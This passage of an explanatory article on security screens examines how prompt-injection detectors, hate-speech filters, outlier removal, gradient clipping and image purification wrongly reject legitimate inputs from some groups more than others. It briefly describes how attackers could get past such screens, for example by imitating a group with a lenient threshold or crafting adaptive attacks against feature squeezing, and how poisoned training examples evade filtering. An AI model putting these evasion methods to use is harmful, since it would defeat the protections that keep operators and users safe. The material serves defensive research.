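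The comparison also does not establish the cause, because sentences about different groups differ in other ways. Wang and Song (2026), in *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, kept the wording fixed by inserting the name of each of seven groups into 421 sentence templates, then asked four language models whether each result was hateful. In the 96 harmless templates, most differences between groups in false rejections disappeared. The differences in the full benchmark came largely from reclaimed slurs (insults that members of a group use among themselves), which the benchmark includes for only some groups.

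In these four models, merely mentioning a group caused few false rejections. Detectors still block harmless uses of reclaimed slurs, but making a detector ignore the names of groups wouldn't help much with this. It would have to learn how the group uses the word.

Screens for prompt injection can also flag one kind of legitimate input much more often than another. In an extreme case, one detector in Liu's tests flagged 0.5% of web pages but 66.9% of one set of tool outputs. *Securing AI Agents Against Prompt Injection Attacks* (2025) reports that a set of defences flagged 5.7% of legitimate retrieved text, mostly passages that resembled instructions, such as technical documentation.

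A web page's format can affect whether a detector wrongly rejects it, even when the content is the same. In *BrowseSafe++*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built 38,675 pairs of web pages that differ only in whether they contain an injection, and converted each page into several formats. Their own text detector wrongly flagged 1.35% of the clean pages when they were in HTML and 7.40% when they were in Markdown. An operator who tested the detector on HTML and later switched to Markdown could see more than five times as many false rejections.

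When asked to look for injections, GPT-6 Astra flagged about 14% of the clean HTML pages and caught about 97% of the attacked ones. Claude Opus 5.5 flagged only 4% of the clean pages but missed about a fifth of the attacks.

The pairs can also help reduce false rejections. A detector trained on attacked and clean pages from different sources can learn to recognise the topic or layout of the attacked pages instead of the attack itself. Chen and colleagues trained theirs on both versions of each page and penalised it unless the attacked version scored clearly higher. Both versions have the same topic, layout and language, so these can't explain the difference in score. However, the low false-rejection rate was measured on test pages built in the same way as the training pages, and the detector may do worse on other websites.

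Evidence across languages is weaker. *Sentra-Guard* (2025) describes a detector that translates prompts before checking them, and claims it falsely rejects fewer than 2.1% of legitimate prompts in English, French, Spanish, Arabic and Hindi. But the paper also reports eight errors alongside 24,144 correct results out of 24,145, which would mean only one error, so the claim needs independent testing.

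### Models that decline to answer when unsure

Some systems screen inputs by the model's confidence, answering only when it is above a threshold and otherwise leaving the decision to someone such as a doctor. Jones, Sagawa and colleagues tested this on five datasets of photographs, text and chest X-rays in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (2020). Average accuracy on the inputs the model answered rose on all five, but accuracy rose less or fell for the groups where it was lowest at the start.

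The task in the MultiNLI dataset is to decide whether one sentence follows from another. When the model answered only the half of the questions it was most confident about, accuracy rose from 77% to 95% for the second-worst group and from 65% to 75% for the worst, so the gap between them grew from 12 to 20 percentage points. On CelebA, where the model had to identify hair colour in celebrity photographs, accuracy for the worst group fell as the model abstained more often.

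To explain this, Jones and colleagues define the margin $m$ of an answer as the model's confidence if the answer is right, and minus that confidence if it is wrong. With a confidence threshold $\tau$, the accuracy of the answers that remain is

$$\frac{P(m \ge \tau)}{P(m \ge \tau) + P(m \le -\tau)}$$

Suppose two groups have normally distributed margins with a standard deviation of 1, and the threshold is 1.

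| Average margin of the group | Accuracy if the model always answers | Share of inputs it declines | Accuracy on the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84% | 48% | 96% |
| −0.25 | 40% | 67% | 32% |

Abstaining removes the answers with margins near zero. In the second group, confident mistakes outnumber confident correct answers, so abstaining lowers the accuracy of the answers that remain. The model also declines more of this group's inputs. For bell-shaped distributions like these, abstaining raises a group's accuracy if the model starts out right more than half the time and lowers it if less than half.

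The X-rays show why this could be dangerous. The model's task was to detect fluid around the lung, which doctors often treat with a chest tube. Because the fluid and the tube usually appear together, a model can learn to detect the tube instead. It may then miss the fluid with high confidence in patients who have no tube, some of whom nobody has diagnosed or treated. Because its confidence is high, the model won't refer those patients to a doctor.

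Jones and colleagues also trained models to perform well on the group with the lowest accuracy instead of on average. Accuracy was then similar across groups before the models abstained on any inputs, and abstaining improved it for every group. This training requires group labels for all training examples, which developers often don't have.

### What a rare training example is worth

A developer who discards outliers from training data may be discarding the model's only examples of rare cases. Vitaly Feldman's *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (2020) argues that a model may have to memorise such examples to be as accurate as possible. The argument runs roughly like this:

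1. Most data contain a few common kinds of input and a very large number of rare ones.
2. A training set will therefore contain many kinds exactly once.
3. A learning algorithm can't tell whether a lone example belongs to a rare kind that will appear again or is an error that won't.
4. Fitting an error usually costs little, because few later inputs resemble it. Ignoring a rare kind costs accuracy every time it reappears. If enough of the lone examples are rare kinds, the algorithm does better by fitting them all.

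Suppose there are 1,000 rare kinds of road sign, each making up one in 100,000 photographs, and the training set has 100,000 photographs. On average, about 368 kinds will be missing from the set, 368 will appear once and 264 will appear more than once. If the model recognises any kind it has trained on, it will recognise 63% of the rare signs it meets. If a filter first removes the kinds that appear only once, the model will recognise 26%. Overall accuracy falls by less than 0.4 percentage points, so the developer may not notice.

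Feldman and Chiyuan Zhang tested the argument in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why* (2020). They measured how far a model had memorised training example $i$ by

$$\text{mem}(i) = P(\text{correct on } i \mid \text{trained with } i) - P(\text{correct on } i \mid \text{trained without } i)$$

If a network labels a photograph correctly 90% of the time when trained on it and 20% of the time otherwise, the score is 0.7. These probabilities were estimated by training thousands of networks on random subsets of the data. Some memorised photographs helped a network label a particular test photograph, and the two photographs often showed very similar objects.

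A training example can look odd to the model and still be unusually useful. Feldman and Zhang found 964 such examples among the 50,000 in CIFAR-100's training set. Removing them reduced test accuracy by about 2.5 percentage points, roughly as much as removing 11,000 examples at random. These examples were chosen because they were known to help on the test set, so the average outlier probably helps much less, and some outliers are mislabelled.

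Poisoned examples can be hard to distinguish from unusual legitimate ones. Yang, Liu and Mirzasoleiman (2022), in *Not All Poisons are Created Equal*, found that discarding the examples with the highest loss or the lowest confidence removed many clean examples and missed the poisoned ones that made an attack work. They propose discarding isolated examples, meaning those that change the model in a direction no similar example shares. They report only a slight loss of accuracy on ordinary images, but a lone photograph of a rare sign might also be isolated and therefore discarded.

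The NSA and its partner agencies advise developers to remove statistically deviant examples before training, and elsewhere to make sure the data represent all the relevant information, but they don't reconcile the two aims. For data collected from the open web, they suggest trusting a picture and its caption only if the pair appears on many websites. An attacker would then have to poison many sites, but the rule would also exclude anything that only one site has documented.

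The same guidance includes a check that doesn't reject files for being rare. Whoever compiles a dataset can record a cryptographic hash of each file, a short code that almost certainly changes if anyone alters the file. A developer who downloads the file later can recompute the hash and discard the file if the codes differ. An unaltered rare photograph therefore passes, but so does a file that was poisoned before anyone recorded its hash.

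### A separate threshold for each group

An operator can equalise false-rejection rates by ranking each input only against reference inputs from its own group. In the opening example, suppose scores have a standard deviation of 1 in both groups and average 0 in the larger group. Thresholds of 2.33 for the larger group and 3.65 for the smaller would then give both a false-rejection rate of 1%. The overall rate would stay at 1%, but the larger group's rate would double from 0.5%.

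This needs enough reference data from every group. If 5% of the operator's 1,000 reference inputs come from the smaller group, that group has only 50. Ranking by conformal p-value needs at least 99 before it can flag anything at a 1% limit.

An attacker can exploit the more lenient threshold by imitating the group that gets it. Suppose attacks score 4 on average, also with a standard deviation of 1. The screen would catch 95% of them at a threshold of 2.33 but only 64% at 3.65. If the operator assigns groups by the language of a message, an attacker can write in the language that gets the higher threshold. It is safer to assign groups by something the attacker can't choose freely, such as the hospital that holds the account, although an attacker could still steal an account.

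Imitating a group's inputs may also change an attack's score or how well it works. An instruction translated into Welsh might look more unusual than the English original, or the model might be less likely to follow it. The operator can measure these changes only by testing imitation attacks for each group.

A filter can reject legitimate messages about every group at the same rate and still miss more abuse of some groups than of others. Wang and Song found that two of their four models missed hateful statements about women more often than identical statements about other groups, by 8.3 and 4.4 percentage points. The models' explanations often attributed the statement to personal dislike when its target was women. Giving the models a definition of hate speech that listed sex as a protected characteristic did not close the gap. A more lenient threshold for messages that mention a frequently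 abused group could let more of that abuse through.

### Reducing an example's weight

A developer can keep a suspicious training example but limit its influence. During training, each example produces a gradient, a list of numbers saying how to change the model's parameters to fit that example better. *Gradient clipping* shortens any gradient $g$ that is longer than a chosen limit $C$:

$$g \;\to\; g \times \min\!\left(1, \frac{C}{\lVert g \rVert}\right)$$

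Suppose 99 ordinary examples have gradients of length 1, a poisoned one has a gradient of length 50, and they all point the same way. The poisoned example supplies 34% of the total change to the model. If gradient length is limited to 1, it supplies 1%.

In *On the Effectiveness of Mitigating Data Poisoning Attacks with Gradient Shaping*, Hong, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2020) found that poisoned examples tend to produce gradients that are longer than those of clean examples and point in different directions. They tested a training method that clips each gradient and adds random noise. It halved the damage from randomly changed labels and stopped a targeted attack that used one poisoned example. When the attacker could add several poisoned examples, the method increased the number needed for the attack to succeed. It did little against a strong attack designed by Steinhardt and colleagues,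 which Hong and colleagues consider unrealistic.

Clipping can also reduce the influence of rare legitimate examples, since examples that a model fits badly usually have large gradients. In *Differential Privacy Has Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy* (2019), Bagdasaryan, Poursaeed and Shmatikov found that training with clipping and noise reduced accuracy most for under-represented groups. In experiments by Geiping and colleagues, strong protection of this kind lowered overall accuracy by more than 20 percentage points.

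Another option is to multiply each example's loss by a weight based on its anomaly score instead of deleting it. The model still learns something from a snowy road sign with a weight of 0.2. But an attacker who expects this can compensate by inserting five times as many poisoned examples.

### Holding inputs for human review

Sending flagged inputs to a human reviewer avoids automatic rejection, but it still delays some groups more often than others. In the opening example, the smaller group sends 5% of the legitimate inputs but 53% of those flagged, so most of the honest users delayed would belong to that group. Reviewers may also need scarce skills, such as fluency in the language of the message.

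Reviewers can correct many of a screen's mistakes. Stranisci and colleagues asked two linguistics students whether they would remove each of 500 sentences from a training set. The students would have kept 91.3% of the sentences that guardrails flagged and 88.5% of those that filters flagged. These figures probably exaggerate how often the systems are wrong in general, because the researchers chose many sentences on which the systems disagreed.

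The students gave the same answer 85% of the time. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and equals 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.46. Sometimes they wanted to remove text that objectified sex workers, and sometimes they wanted to keep similar text so that sex workers would not disappear from the data. Unless the operator sets a policy for such cases, the outcome will depend on who reviews the input.

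Human reviewers have their own biases. In a 2022 study described in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, people who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs were more likely to rate African American English as toxic. Telling reviewers the likely dialect might help, as it did with the tweets. Otherwise, a developer who retrains a detector on reviewers' decisions will pass their biases on to it.

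### Altering the input

An operator can also try to remove an attack from an image and let the model process what is left. *Feature squeezing*, which Xu, Evans and Qi proposed in 2017, does this by reducing detail, such as by smoothing the image or using fewer shades of colour. The screen compares the model's outputs for the original and simplified images and flags the input if the outputs differ too much.

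Suppose the screen reduces 256 levels of brightness to eight, spaced about 36 apart. If an attacker brightens a pixel by 8, the pixel has about a 78% chance of rounding to the same level as before, which removes the change. Otherwise, it rounds to the next level and the change grows to about 36. A faint shadow on an X-ray that differs from its surroundings by 8 levels would mostly disappear too, because rounding has the same effect whether an attacker or a tumour caused the difference.

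Later researchers designed adaptive attacks that still worked after the simplification. An attacker who knows how the screen rounds pixel values can choose changes that push those values across the boundary between two levels.

*Diffusion purification* removes adversarial perturbations and replaces image detail lost in the process. The screen adds enough random noise to mask a perturbation, then removes the noise with a diffusion model, which has learned to turn noisy images into clean ones. In *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (2022), Nie and colleagues reported accuracy of about 71% on CIFAR-10 images attacked with perturbations limited to 8/255, and about 89% on untouched images. Stronger attacks in later studies considerably reduced the accuracy on attacked images. The process is also slow, because the diffusion model removes the noise in many small steps.

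The amount of noise determines the balance between security and accuracy. Too little leaves some of the perturbation in place, while too much hides parts of the original, which the diffusion model tends to fill in with what was common in its training data. It might replace an unusual mark on a road sign with an ordinary one, or a small fracture with unbroken bone.

The sender of such an input would get an answer instead of a rejection, and both they and the operator might be unaware that the answer was based on a changed image. A hospital could reduce this risk by keeping the original and asking a doctor to look at it whenever purification changes the model's answer. It would also have to test purification separately on X-rays of rare conditions, because a test on ordinary X-rays would include too few rare cases to show the damage.
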